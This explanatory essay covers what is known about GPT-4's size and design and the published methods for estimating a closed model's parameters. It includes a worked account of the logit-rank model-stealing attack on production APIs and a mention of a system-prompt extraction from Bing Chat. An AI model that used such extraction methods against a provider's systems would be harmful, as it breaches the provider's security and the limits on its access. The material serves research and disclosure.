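OpenAI's stated reasons for leaving technical details out of the GPT-4 report were "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told *The Verge* the day after the report came out that competition mattered more for the moment, because GPT-4 had been hard to develop and many companies wanted to do the same thing. He said safety would become the more important reason as models grew more powerful, and that OpenAI's earlier openness had been a mistake. Kahn (2023), in *With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe’*, quoted Sutskever on a "recipe for producing magic", roughly the information the report omits.

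Critics objected to OpenAI's limited disclosure for different reasons. William Falcon, who runs Lightning AI, could accept trade secrets but not a long, academic-style paper that left out what other researchers would need. He called the paper "masquerading as research". Ben Schmidt of Nomic AI argued that people need to know what a model learned from to judge where its biases make it unsafe to use. Sasha Luccioni of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, told *Nature* that closed models were a dead end for science because nobody else could build on them.

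The competitive reason is easy to believe and explains every omission. The safety reason explains fewer of them. A detailed training method could help a reckless developer catch up, and published weights would let anyone remove the model's refusals. It is harder to see how a parameter count or a list of licensed data sources would help someone do harm, and Schmidt wanted the data disclosed for safety reasons. OpenAI wrote that it planned to give further technical details to additional third parties, who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. It has not made those details public.

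### Where "1.8 trillion" comes from

The number that people most often attach to GPT-4 has a short and rather tangled history.

On 24 March 2023, ten days after GPT-4's release, the news site Semafor reported that the model had 1 trillion parameters. Thompson (2023), a widely used web page on the model, quotes Semafor as having spoken to eight people "familiar with the inside story". That story was about Elon Musk, Sam Altman (OpenAI's chief executive) and the history of the company, so the quotation doesn't show that more than one of the eight vouched for the parameter count. Thompson's own figure is 1.76 trillion, with the Semafor article cited in the footnote.

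The higher figure came from George Hotz, a hacker and entrepreneur, on a podcast that June. He described GPT-4 as eight models of 220 billion parameters each, or 1.76 trillion in total. This was a loose description of a mixture of experts, a design that uses only some of its parameters for each token. Soumith Chintala, a co-creator of the programming library PyTorch, replied online that he might have heard the same, and that people were passing such information around but did not want to say it aloud.

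In July 2023 the research firm SemiAnalysis published a much more detailed account. It described 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each, two of which work on any given token, plus about 55 billion parameters that every token uses. The arithmetic is simple:

- total: 16 × 111 + 55 = 1,831 billion, or about 1.8 trillion
- active for each token: 2 × 111 + 55 = 277 billion, or about 280 billion

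SemiAnalysis also put the training data at about 13 trillion tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, which gives 6 × 280 billion × 13 trillion, or about 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations. This matches the firm's own figure for training compute, so the account is coherent, but the match doesn't confirm it, because anyone who knows the rule could invent figures that agree.

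In March 2024, the chip maker Nvidia presented its new Blackwell chips with a model labelled "GPT-MoE-1.8T", where MoE stands for mixture of experts. Many people took this as confirmation that GPT-4 has about 1.8 trillion parameters. In Rex 五四三's transcript of the keynote, *黃仁勳講稿|2024 GTC*, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says that "the state of the art" OpenAI model has approximately 1.8 trillion parameters, but he doesn't name GPT-4 in that sentence. AIwire (2024) identified the model as GPT-4 in its report on the talk. Nvidia's own technical post about the new system discusses GPT-MoE-1.8T without mentioning GPT-4 or OpenAI.

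Nvidia could well have known the figure first-hand, since it supplies the chips and Huang recalled in the same talk that he had delivered the company's first AI supercomputer to OpenAI by hand. But Nvidia could also have repeated a figure already in circulation. Later in the keynote, Huang said that training such a model had "apparently" taken three to five months on 25,000 A100 chips. The word "apparently" suggests second-hand knowledge, and SemiAnalysis had published nearly the same numbers eight months earlier.

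The four reports don't amount to four independent sources. Semafor gave a different total. Hotz and SemiAnalysis nearly agree on the total but not on the number of experts, which suggests that SemiAnalysis didn't simply copy Hotz, although both could have picked up versions of the same leak. Nvidia may or may not have had its own information. The figure of 1.8 trillion parameters seems more likely than not to be roughly right, because well-placed people kept repeating it and nobody with access has offered a better number. The case that GPT-4 uses some kind of mixture of experts is a little stronger, since it doesn't depend on getting the number of experts right.

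People have also searched the technical report for hints that GPT-4 is a mixture of experts. The report cites two papers on that design, but the citations aren't evidence either way, because they appear in a string of 34 references about progress in the field, alongside papers on designs that GPT-4 may not use.

### Nothing firmer from the courts

Lawsuits have not settled the matter, although a court can order a company to hand over documents. *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025), a review of such disputes by the law firm Debevoise, reports that in *The New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI, the court let the newspaper's side inspect ChatGPT's source code, but only in a secure room with no internet connection. Some outsiders may therefore know more about OpenAI's systems than they are free to say.

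Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, complained in his first lawsuit against the company, in 2024, that GPT-4's design was a secret from everyone except OpenAI and, he believed, Microsoft. A later case over the company's change to a for-profit structure reached a jury in May 2026, after about two weeks of testimony. Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026) describes a trial about the company's history and its founders' falling-out rather than its engineering. A week later, a judge ordered OpenAI to give the copyright plaintiffs the sworn testimony three executives gave in Musk's case (Weld, *OpenAI Must Produce Musk Case Depos In NY Copyright MDL*, 2026).

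None of this seems to have made GPT-4's parameter count public. That same summer, *OpenAI曝光GPT-6！传10万亿参数，8月强行发布*, an article about GPT-6's size on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, still described GPT-4's 1.8 trillion parameters as an estimate.

### What OpenAI published about gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Nearly everything that the GPT-4 report left out about architecture is public for these models. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the following details for the larger model.

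| | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 116.8 billion | Not disclosed |
| Active parameters per token | 5.1 billion | Not disclosed |
| Layers | 36 | Not disclosed |
| Attention heads per layer | 64 | Not disclosed |
| Experts per layer | 128, with 4 in use for each token | Not disclosed |
| Hidden dimension | 2,880 | Not disclosed |
| Training time | 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips | Not disclosed |
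| Training data | "Trillions of tokens" of text, with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge | Public and licensed data |
| Weights | Free to download | Private |

The figures also show how a mixture of experts works. In each layer, a small component called a router scores each of the 128 experts for the current token. The four with the highest scores process the token, and the layer combines their results, weighted by score. These expert blocks contain 114.7 billion parameters, nearly all of the model's total. Since only 4 of every 128 experts process a token, about 3.6 billion of those parameters are active. Attention adds 0.96 billion, and the last step, which scores every possible token, adds 0.58 billion. The sum is about 5.1 billion, as OpenAI states. A sceptic can also count the parameters in the downloaded gpt-oss file, but neither check is possible for GPT-4.

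Outsiders can run gpt-oss-120b on a single graphics chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. They can switch off an expert to see which abilities suffer, train the model further, or keep an exact copy so that others can repeat an experiment years later. With GPT-4, they could only send text or images to OpenAI's computers and study the responses. gpt-oss-120b scores up to 90.0% on MMLU, compared with GPT-4's 86.4%, but it writes out long reasoning before answering, so the scores aren't strictly comparable.

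OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss but disclosed little about its training data. It gives a cutoff date of June 2024 and mentions a filter for hazardous material, especially about biological weapons, but it doesn't list the sources. Finding out whether the training data included a certain exam question is therefore not much easier for gpt-oss than for GPT-4.

The model card also bears on the safety argument of 2023. OpenAI warns that attackers could train the refusals out of an open-weight model and that it could not then withdraw the model. To test this risk, it trained gpt-oss-120b to be as dangerous as it could in biology, chemistry and hacking, and concluded that the result stayed below its threshold for "high" capability. These concerns are about releasing weights, and OpenAI evidently saw no comparable danger in publishing the number of layers or experts. Its defenders could fairly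 reply that the same details would have helped rivals more in 2023, because GPT-4 was the leading model of its day and gpt-oss was not, but that is mostly a competitive reason for secrecy rather than a safety one.

### A transparency score of 49

Researchers at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models and elsewhere have tried to measure this kind of openness with the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which has 100 yes-or-no indicators. GPT-4 scored 49 in the May 2024 edition, one point more than in the first edition seven months earlier.

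Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI* (2024), the index's report on GPT-4, gave the model four of the 26 points for indicators about the training data, the people who prepared the data, access to the data, and the computing behind the model. OpenAI earned those four points by describing how it curated the data, filtered out harmful content and protected data workers, and by disclosing who owned the hardware. GPT-4 got no points for the size or sources of the data, the workers' wages, or the amount of computing or energy used. It got 45 points from the other 74 indicators, which cover matters such as the model's abilities, its risks and the rules for using it.

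A single total is therefore a poor guide to whether outsiders can explain where GPT-4's abilities came from. The total also depends on how strictly the scorers read each indicator. They gave GPT-4 no point for disclosing its use of human labour, for instance, because OpenAI had described this work without making clear which stages of data preparation involved it.

The third edition came out in December 2025 and assessed newer models against revised indicators. The average score fell from 58 to 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each, and companies were again most secretive about their training data and computing. The two averages are hard to compare because the indicators and the list of companies changed, but it is difficult to see a trend towards openness in them.

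### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act turns some of this disclosure into a legal duty. It requires developers of general-purpose models to give different things to different people:

- **Regulators** can ask for technical documentation that includes the architecture, the number of parameters, the training process, the data and the computing used.
- **Firms that build products on the model** must get enough information to understand its abilities and limits. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, they can learn the size as a range, and the top range is simply "more than 1 trillion".
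- **The public** gets a summary of the training content, on an official template that asks for the main datasets and the most heavily used websites, but not for every work.

Developers must also have a policy for complying with copyright law. Those whose models were trained with more than 10²⁵ operations have further duties, including assessing risks and reporting serious incidents. GPT-4 would probably exceed that threshold. SemiAnalysis's figures put its training at about twice the threshold, and Huang's rough calculation for a 1.8-trillion-parameter model put it at three times the threshold or more.

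These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Models already on the market before 2 August 2025, including GPT-4, have until 2 August 2027 to comply. OpenAI scheduled the last versions of GPT-4 to shut down in October 2026, so the Act will probably never require OpenAI to document the model. If it did, regulators would have to keep trade secrets confidential, and the public would get the data summary but no parameter count.

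### GPT-4 at the end of 2026

OpenAI replaced GPT-4 in ChatGPT with a newer model, GPT-4o, in April 2025. OpenAI (2026) then announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT too, on 13 February 2026. Programmers could use GPT-4 for longer, through fixed, dated versions called snapshots. According to *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, the company emailed customers that it would shut down the June 2023 snapshot and the later GPT-4 Turbo on 23 October 2026, along with the versions that customers had trained further. A user's list in the same thread gives 26 March 2026 as the shutdown date for the original March 2023 snapshot.

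By mid-November, OpenAI had removed GPT-4 from its list of upcoming shutdowns, which is consistent with a shutdown in October as scheduled. The remaining GPT-4o text models were due to be shut down on 14 January 2027. OpenAI says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity for a model through its sales team after the shutdown, so a few customers might still be running GPT-4 privately.

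Researchers outside OpenAI can no longer run new tests on GPT-4 or repeat old ones to check published results, so they have to rely on what people recorded while it was available.

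## Estimating GPT-4's size from its outputs

While OpenAI sold access to GPT-4, anyone could send it questions and keep the answers. Researchers have found several ways to estimate a closed model's size from its answers, output probabilities, or response times. Only one of these methods has a published test result for GPT-4, an estimate of roughly 200 billion to 2 trillion parameters.

### Asking the model

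Asking GPT-4 how many parameters it has does not reveal its size, because a model has no way to count its own weights. GPT-4's training text was written before the model was finished, so it may contain predictions of the model's size but not a report of it. OpenAI could have supplied the number later, through post-training or a system prompt, but it was trying to keep the number secret.

Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on GPT-4, illustrates where such answers come from. In February 2023 Kevin Liu, a Stanford student, got it to print its hidden instructions, including a line that gave its knowledge cutoff as some point in 2021. If a user asked Bing how recent its knowledge was, the answer probably came from that line and not from self-inspection. Bing could also search the web, so a question about its size could return other people's guesses. The leaked figure of 1.8 trillion is now widely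 repeated online, so a newer model that repeats it adds no evidence.

### The rank of a table of scores

The numbers GPT-4 computes to choose its words are more informative about its size than the words themselves. Like microgpt, GPT-4 ends by turning an internal list of numbers into a score for each of the roughly 100,000 tokens in its vocabulary. The list is almost certainly much shorter than that, so the scores all depend on far fewer numbers, which leaves a pattern in them.

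A toy model with four tokens and a hidden dimension of 2 is enough to show the pattern. For each prompt, the model computes two hidden numbers, a and b. The last weights give token A a score of a, token B a score of b, token C a score of a + b and token D a score of a − b. In matrix notation this is

scores = W × h,

where h is the hidden list and W is a grid of weights with four rows and two columns. Suppose three prompts produce the hidden lists (2, 1), (1, 3) and (4, 7). An outsider sees only the scores:

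| | Token A | Token B | Token C | Token D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prompt 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | −2 |
| Prompt 3 | 4 | 7 | 11 | −3 |

The row for prompt 3 equals the row for prompt 1 plus twice the row for prompt 2. For token C, 3 + 2 × 4 = 11. Every further prompt would also give a weighted sum of the first two rows, because only two hidden numbers can vary. The number of independent rows in a table is its rank. Here the rank is 2, which is the hidden dimension. If the four scores could vary freely, more prompts would raise the rank to 4.

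Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, applied this idea to real models. They first tested it on six open-weight models. With Pythia-1.4B, which has a hidden dimension of 2,048, new prompts kept adding independent rows until there were about 2,048, and then stopped. (Because computers round numbers, in practice the researchers look for a sharp drop in how much each extra row contributes.) Their estimates were within one of the true hidden dimension for five of the six models. For GPT-2 Small, they measured 757 instead of 768 because the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

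Carlini and colleagues then measured three of OpenAI's commercial models, with the company's permission. They found that the older models ada and babbage have hidden dimensions of 1,024 and 2,048, and recovered the complete last layer of weights for both for less than $20. Finding the hidden dimension of gpt-3.5-turbo cost less than $200, and they estimated that recovering its last layer would cost less than $2,000. They deleted the data afterwards and, at OpenAI's request, did not publish gpt-3.5-turbo's hidden dimension. Finlayson and colleagues independently found the same weakness and published an estimate of about 4,096 for that dimension.

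Outsiders can recover weights for this layer that produce the same scores as the real ones, but they can't tell which of many equivalent sets the model contains. In the toy model, for example, doubling every value of a and halving the weights that multiply it would leave the scores unchanged.

GPT-4's interface was vulnerable to the same method, but Carlini and colleagues published no hidden dimension for GPT-4. They warned the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the method or make it more expensive. The original method relied on customers being able to adjust the scores of particular tokens. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most providers have withdrawn that option and now reveal a probability only for the token the model chose.

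GPT-4's hidden dimension would not have been enough to determine its parameter count. The open-weight model LLaMA 7B has a hidden dimension of 4,096, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has a hidden dimension of 2,880 despite having over fifteen times as many parameters. This is possible because gpt-oss-120b is a mixture-of-experts model, and adding experts increases the parameter count without increasing the hidden dimension.

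### 1,400 obscure facts

A model can work out 17 × 23 without having stored the answer, but it must store a fact such as the founding year of a small town in Maine, and storage takes parameters. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) uses this difference to estimate a model's size. Earlier research suggests that a transformer can hold roughly 2 to 4 bits of factual information per parameter, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. A founding year within the past five centuries takes about 9 bits. Better training may help a small model reason like a larger one, but Li argues that it can't greatly increase the number of such facts the model can store.

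The evidence supports this fairly well. Among 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026, newer models got about as many of these facts right as older ones of the same size. But on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, scores for models of a given size rose by about 2 percentage points a month. An exam score is therefore a poor guide to a model's size unless the model's release date is also known.

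Li's test originally had 1,400 questions in seven tiers of 200. Li sorted the questions with six reference models, from one with half a billion parameters to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A question's tier depends on the smallest reference model that got it right, and the seventh tier holds questions that all six got wrong. Many of the harder questions ask for a computer scientist's field of research and one piece of evidence, such as a paper or an employer. A correct field without good evidence earns half a point. Another AI model grades the answers. Li later removed 89 ambiguous or faulty questions, which left 1,311.

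GPT-4's results fall steadily as the questions get harder.

| Tier | Example | GPT-4's score | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The capital of Norway | 99% | 1% |
| 2 | The composer of the *Enigma Variations* | 99% | 1% |
| 3 | The year of the Battle of Hastings | 97% | 3% |
| 4 | Peter Druschel's field of research | 82% | 9% |
| 5 | The founding year of Eliot, Maine | 67% | 9% |
| 6 | Jeffrey Helt's field of research | 26% | 25% |
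| 7 | The country where Tadekho Hill is | 9% | 22% |

The average over the seven tiers is 68.6%. (The two columns don't add up to 100% because GPT-4 sometimes declined to answer or earned half a point.)

To turn such a score into a size, Li tested 93 open-weight models with known sizes, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, and fitted a straight line:

accuracy = 0.159 × log₁₀(N) + 0.242,

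where N is the number of parameters in billions. Each tenfold increase in size adds 15.9 percentage points. The line has an R² of 0.910, so it accounts for 91% of the variation in accuracy between the models.

That number slightly overstates how well the method works, because it's easier to fit a line through models that range from tiny to enormous. Among the 41 mixture-of-experts models, most of which are large, R² is only 0.67. A better test is to leave out one model at a time and predict its size from the other 92. When Li did this, the typical prediction was wrong by a factor of 1.48, and 72% were within a factor of two. The true size should be within a factor of about 3.2 of the prediction 90% of the time.

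### The calculation for GPT-4

Li's results include GPT-4's score but no estimate of its size from the line. They list the model as "1.8T", the leaked figure, which Li did not use to fit the line. Anyone can do the missing calculation:

- 0.686 − 0.242 = 0.444
- 0.444 ÷ 0.159 = 2.79
- 10 to the power of 2.79 is about 620, so N is about 620 billion

Li's published estimate for GPT-5.1, which scored 68.7%, is 634 billion parameters. Working down from that gives about 625 billion for GPT-4, and the small difference is due to rounding. Dividing and multiplying the GPT-4 estimate by 3.2 gives a range of roughly 195 billion to 2 trillion.

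The leaked figure of 1.8 trillion parameters and the earlier report of 1 trillion both fall inside this range, with 1.8 trillion near the top. The range is wide enough to also include 250 billion, which no one has suggested. GPT-4 didn't score like a model with 20 billion parameters, a result that would have contradicted both reports. The test can't show which report is right, though its central estimate is closer to 1 trillion.

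A model with 1.8 trillion parameters that sat exactly on the line would score 76.0%, 7.4 points more than GPT-4. The scores of open-weight models help show how much that gap means. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, scored 68.8%, almost the same as GPT-4, but Kimi K2, with a trillion, scored only 69.2%. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion, scored 77.3% when it reasoned before answering and 60.1% when it didn't. The line gives an estimate of 2.2 trillion parameters from the first score and 181 billion from the second.

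Li lists the model as "gpt-4", without saying which dated snapshot answered the questions. Post-training can change how readily a model answers, so a different snapshot might have scored somewhat differently even if both came from the same pretraining run.

### When a model declines to answer

Li's scoring gives no points for a refusal, even if the model would have answered correctly, so refusals can greatly lower a size estimate. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6%, while its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%. On the line, those scores correspond to about 1.1 trillion and about 50 billion parameters. But in the fifth tier the newer model declined 85% of the questions and the older one only 15%, so most of the difference probably comes from caution rather than size. Li therefore treats the estimates for cautious models as lower bounds.

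GPT-4 was moderately cautious. In the sixth tier, it answered 25% of the questions incorrectly and declined to answer up to half. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in 2025, answered 52% incorrectly and hardly ever declined. Guesses are sometimes right, through luck or partial knowledge, so GPT-4 would probably have scored higher if it had guessed more.

To gain the 7.4 points needed to match a typical model with 1.8 trillion parameters, GPT-4 would have had to correctly answer at least a third of the questions it left unanswered. That seems like a lot, given how obscure the questions are, but refusals could explain part of the gap.

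Training data could explain some of the rest. The facts a model can recall reflect what it has stored, which may be less than it could store. GPT-4 finished training before the release of any model in Li's comparison over time, and some of the more obscure researchers may have had little written about them by then. A large model that saw few of these facts, or saw each only once or twice, would look smaller than it is.

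The estimate can also be too high. Li scored GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper version from late 2023, at 72.2%, which corresponds to about a trillion parameters. It would be strange for OpenAI to charge less for a larger model. GPT-4 Turbo gave twice as many wrong answers in the sixth tier as GPT-4, so it was guessing more, and it had newer training data. Either could have raised its score without extra parameters.

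### GPT-5.5 at 9.7, 1.5 and 4.7 trillion

The first version of Li's paper, from April 2026, gave much more dramatic results, including an estimate of 9.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5 that spread widely online. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) reran the analysis in *Sanity-checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes* and found two serious problems.

The first version subtracted a point for each wrong answer. Under that rule, a small model that gets 5% of a tier right and 90% wrong should score −85%. The paper said it kept such negative scores, but the code replaced them with zero. This inflated small models' scores and flattened the line, so a given gain in accuracy corresponded to a larger gain in size, and the estimates for the best models rose sharply.

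Sturb and LawrenceC also flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions as ambiguous or wrong, mostly because several researchers or places had the same name. After they removed these questions and restored the negative scores, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to about 1.5 trillion parameters, with a range from 256 billion to 8.3 trillion. They did not believe this estimate either, and offered it as evidence of how easily the method's results change.

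Li agreed with much of this and explained that AI agents had produced the paper, code and data in about four days, without outside review. Li wrote that "no single point estimate is honest" and that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. The revised version drops the penalty for wrong answers and reports ranges. It puts GPT-5.5 at 4.7 trillion parameters.

GPT-4's estimate is less sensitive to these choices. Applying the old penalty to its published scores gives roughly 750 billion parameters with the floor at zero and 800 billion without a floor, compared with 625 billion in the revised version. The estimates differ less because lines with different slopes lie close together in the middle of the data and spread apart beyond it. GPT-4 scored about the same as several open-weight models of known size, whereas GPT-5.5 scored higher than all of them. GPT-4's estimate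 is therefore more reliable than the ones that made headlines, though the 3.2-fold range still applies.

Sturb and LawrenceC also confirmed Li's finding that factual knowledge at a given size has not grown over time. They were less convinced by Li's claim that a mixture-of-experts model's total parameter count predicts its knowledge much better than its active count. The tested models have fairly similar active counts, which makes the active count look like a worse predictor than it is. This matters for GPT-4 because the leaked total and the leaked active count of about 280 billion are both within the estimated range.

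### Finishing sentences from *Alice in Wonderland*

Nearly every large model has been trained on the classics, probably many times. In *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, Nikolić (2026) gave models short fragments from random places in 37 famous texts, including *Hamlet*, the Bible and the US Constitution, and had them predict the next word. Larger models got more of the words right, presumably because they had memorised more of each text.

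This avoids some of the problems with Li's test. The right answer is printed in the book, so grading doesn't require an AI model, and a model is less likely to refuse. But the method assumes that these texts appeared about equally often in every model's training data. Nikolić could not inspect that data, but found that largely the same texts were easy or hard for different models. The results were much less consistent for four recent and obscure texts.

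Nikolić combined 444 accuracy measurements into one score per model, then fitted a curve relating score to size for 19 open-weight models that use all their parameters for every token. When Nikolić left out one model at a time, the curve predicted each omitted model's size to within a factor of two. A second test checks which of the 19 models a closed model significantly outperforms. The lower bound on the closed model's size is half the curve's estimate or the size of the largest model it outperforms, whichever is higher.

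On 16 mixture-of-experts models, the lower bound never exceeded the true size. But it ranged from 11% to 86% of the true size, so one cannot reliably infer the true size from the bound.

Nikolić did not publish a bound for GPT-4, and left out GPT-4 Turbo because testing it would have cost too much. The nearest results are at least 111 billion parameters for both GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and at least 9 billion for gpt-3.5-turbo. Li's line puts GPT-4o at about 390 billion and GPT-4.1 at 2.2 trillion. These estimates are consistent with Nikolić's bounds, since a lower bound can be correct even if it is far below the true size. But Li's test makes GPT-4.1 more than five times as large as GPT-4o, while Nikolić's curve puts it slightly below GPT-4o, so something other than size must be affecting at least one of the tests.

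Nikolić also points out that GPT-5.4 has the same bound of 111 billion parameters, and suggests that OpenAI may have stopped making its models larger. The shared bound is weak evidence for that. It is the size of Command A, the largest reference model that each of the three OpenAI models clearly beat, and their true sizes could be very different.

### Price and speed

A large model costs more to run than a small one, so a model's price and speed are also some evidence of its size. To produce a token, the provider's chips have to read the active parameters from memory. Suppose a group of chips can read 16 trillion bytes a second and a customer receives 50 tokens a second. The chips can read at most 320 billion bytes per token. If each parameter takes two bytes, the model has at most 160 billion active parameters. If the provider has compressed them to one byte each, the limit is 320 billion.

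An outsider usually doesn't know how much the model is compressed, how many chips it runs on or how many customers share them. Prices add another unknown, because a provider may charge far more than its costs or deliberately sell at a loss. Li puts the uncertainty at a factor of two or more, and Nikolić considers such estimates unreliable because they depend heavily on assumptions about hardware and pricing. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI used this approach to estimate GPT-4o at about 200 billion parameters. That is roughly half of what Li's line gives and above Nikolić's lower bound, which is decent agreement for this field.

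Ellis and colleagues use timing more systematically. Their method, NightVision, combines the delay before a model's first token with the few probabilities that providers still reveal. It estimates the hidden dimension from the probabilities, using the same fact about rank as the 2024 method. A model has to process the entire prompt before it can begin its reply, and the time this takes grows with the prompt's length, the hidden dimension and the number of layers. Since the prompt's length is known and the hidden dimension has been estimated, NightVision can estimate the number of layers from the delay. It then estimates the parameter count from the hidden dimension and the number of layers.

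Ellis and colleagues tested NightVision on 32 open-weight models. Its estimates of the hidden dimension were off by 23% on average, and were exactly right for four models. For models with at least 3 billion parameters, its estimates of depth and parameter count were off by about 53% on average. For a model with 1.8 trillion parameters, a 53% error would be almost a trillion parameters.

NightVision also needs far more data than the older method, more than 200 billion tokens for models with billions of parameters. At GPT-4's original price of $30 per million input tokens, that would have cost at least $6 million, while extracting the last layer of ada or babbage cost less than $20 in 2024. So the interface changes made the leak much more expensive to exploit but didn't close it completely.

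With GPT-4 off the market, Li's 68.6% may remain the best measurement of its kind.

### What a parameter count leaves out

If OpenAI confirmed that GPT-4 has 1.8 trillion parameters, people could better judge whether later models improved through better training or just through size, but they would still not know the value of any parameter.

Even the rank method recovers weights only from the last layer, and the earlier layers perform most of the computation. If GPT-4 had a hidden dimension of 10,000, the last layer would contain about a billion weights, less than a tenth of a percent of the leaked total.

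A model's size also doesn't determine what its weights do. The small networks that learned addition had the same number of parameters but used different sets of frequencies. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4 recall about the same share of Li's obscure facts, but this doesn't show that they solve a legal problem in the same way. The name generator microgpt has 4,192 parameters both before and after training, but it can produce plausible names only after training.

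## Predicting GPT-4's abilities before it was trained

Developers choose a model's parameter count before training starts, but they would much rather know what the finished model will be able to do. GPT-4's training run was too large to repeat with many different settings, so OpenAI refined its methods on much smaller models. It used the results to forecast GPT-4's loss and how often GPT-4 would write a working program.

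### The loss

Researchers had known for some years that the loss of a well-trained language model falls along a smooth curve as developers use more computing. OpenAI fitted this formula to its small models:

L(C) = aCᵇ + c

- C is the amount of computing used in training. OpenAI's graph sets GPT-4 at 1, so a model trained with a ten-thousandth as much computing has a C of 0.0001.
- L(C) is the loss at the end of training.
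- c is the floor, the loss that would remain however much computing the developer used. Text is never fully predictable. No amount of training would tell a model which name a programmer will pick for a variable.
- a is the size of the loss above the floor when C is 1.
- b is a negative number that sets how quickly the loss approaches the floor.

OpenAI did not publish its values for a, b and c, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a developer trains three small models, each with 100 times the compute of the one before, and measures losses of 2.6, 1.8 and 1.4.

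| Computing (large model = 1) | Loss | Loss above the floor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00000001 | 2.6 (measured) | 1.6 |
| 0.000001 | 1.8 (measured) | 0.8 |
| 0.0001 | 1.4 (measured) | 0.4 |
| 0.01 | 1.2 (forecast) | 0.2 |
| 1 | 1.1 (forecast) | 0.1 |

The loss dropped by 0.8 and then by 0.4. If each further hundredfold increase brings half the previous drop, the next two drops are 0.2 and 0.1, and the large model should reach a loss of 1.1. Because the drops keep halving, the loss never falls below 1.0. In the formula, this gives a = 0.1, b = −0.15 and c = 1.0.

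The floor makes a big difference to the forecast. A forecaster who ignored it and assumed the loss would keep falling by 22% per step, as it did between the last two small models, would predict 0.85 for the large one. Small measurement errors matter too. With the floor included, an error of 0.02 in the third model's loss (1.42 instead of 1.40) would raise the forecast by 0.05, to 1.15. Training more small models makes the forecast less sensitive to such errors.

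OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss by fitting a curve to the results of models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. It made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results. The loss measured how well GPT-4 predicted code from OpenAI's internal codebase, which was not in the training data, so the model could not have memorised it. GPT-4's final loss fell almost exactly on the curve.

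Outsiders can't repeat this test because the code is private, and they learned of the forecast only after it had succeeded. Still, the result is impressive for a forecast that extrapolated so far, and it is useful to engineers. A fault in the data or the training program would probably have pushed the loss above the curve, so a loss on the curve suggested that the run had gone as planned.

A model's loss is a limited guide to its abilities because it is an average over a huge number of tokens, many of them easy. Suppose one token in every thousand requires some rare skill, and the probability a model gives the right answer on those tokens rises from 10% to 90%. The model has more or less acquired the skill, but its average loss has fallen by only about 0.002.

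### Working programs

OpenAI based its other forecast on HumanEval, the set of short programming tasks on which GPT-4 later scored 67%. Each task describes a Python function, and a program runs the model's code to check whether it works. If a model succeeds in 20 of 100 attempts at a task, its pass rate on that task is 20%.

OpenAI found that results on a single task were erratic, and sometimes got worse as models grew. The average over many tasks was steadier, and roughly followed a power law:

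−E_P[log(pass_rate(C))] = αC⁻ᵏ

P is a set of tasks, and E_P is the average over that set. The constants α and k are positive, so the right-hand side shrinks as compute increases. The left-hand side uses the negative logarithm of the pass rate, the same kind of penalty as the loss, but applied to whole programs instead of single tokens.

A model that passes one task 50% of the time and another 2% of the time has penalties of 0.69 and 3.91, which average 2.30. A pass rate of 10% has the same penalty, so 10% is the model's typical pass rate in this sense. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the penalty halves whenever computing grows a thousandfold. A model with a typical pass rate of 1% has a penalty of 4.61. A thousand times more computing lowers the penalty to 2.30 and raises the pass rate to 10%. Another thousandfold increase gives a penalty of 1.15 and a pass rate of 32%.

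For this forecast, OpenAI used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and registered its predictions before GPT-4 had finished training. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest of HumanEval's 164 tasks and sorted the others into six groups by how well the smaller models did on them. The report's graph shows the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. According to OpenAI, the predictions for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

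OpenAI didn't explain that miss. One possible reason is that this formula, unlike the one for the loss, doesn't include a minimum that remains however much computing is used, so it implies that enough computing would bring every pass rate to 100%. If some failures remain because a few task descriptions are ambiguous or the model makes occasional errors, they would matter most where the forecast is already close to 100%.

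The 15 missing tasks are the more serious limitation. A pass rate of zero has no logarithm, and a very low one is hard to measure, so OpenAI used only tasks that every model in the fit had solved at least once in a large number of attempts. The forecast therefore predicted how reliable GPT-4 would be at a skill in which the small models already had at least slight ability. It could not have predicted a skill that none of them had shown. OpenAI published no advance forecast for the bar exam or the other exams GPT-4 became famous for.

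### Hindsight Neglect

OpenAI also gave an example of a trend that would have misled a forecaster. It came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a competition to find tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. In one of these tasks, Hindsight Neglect, the model must judge whether a bet was worth taking.

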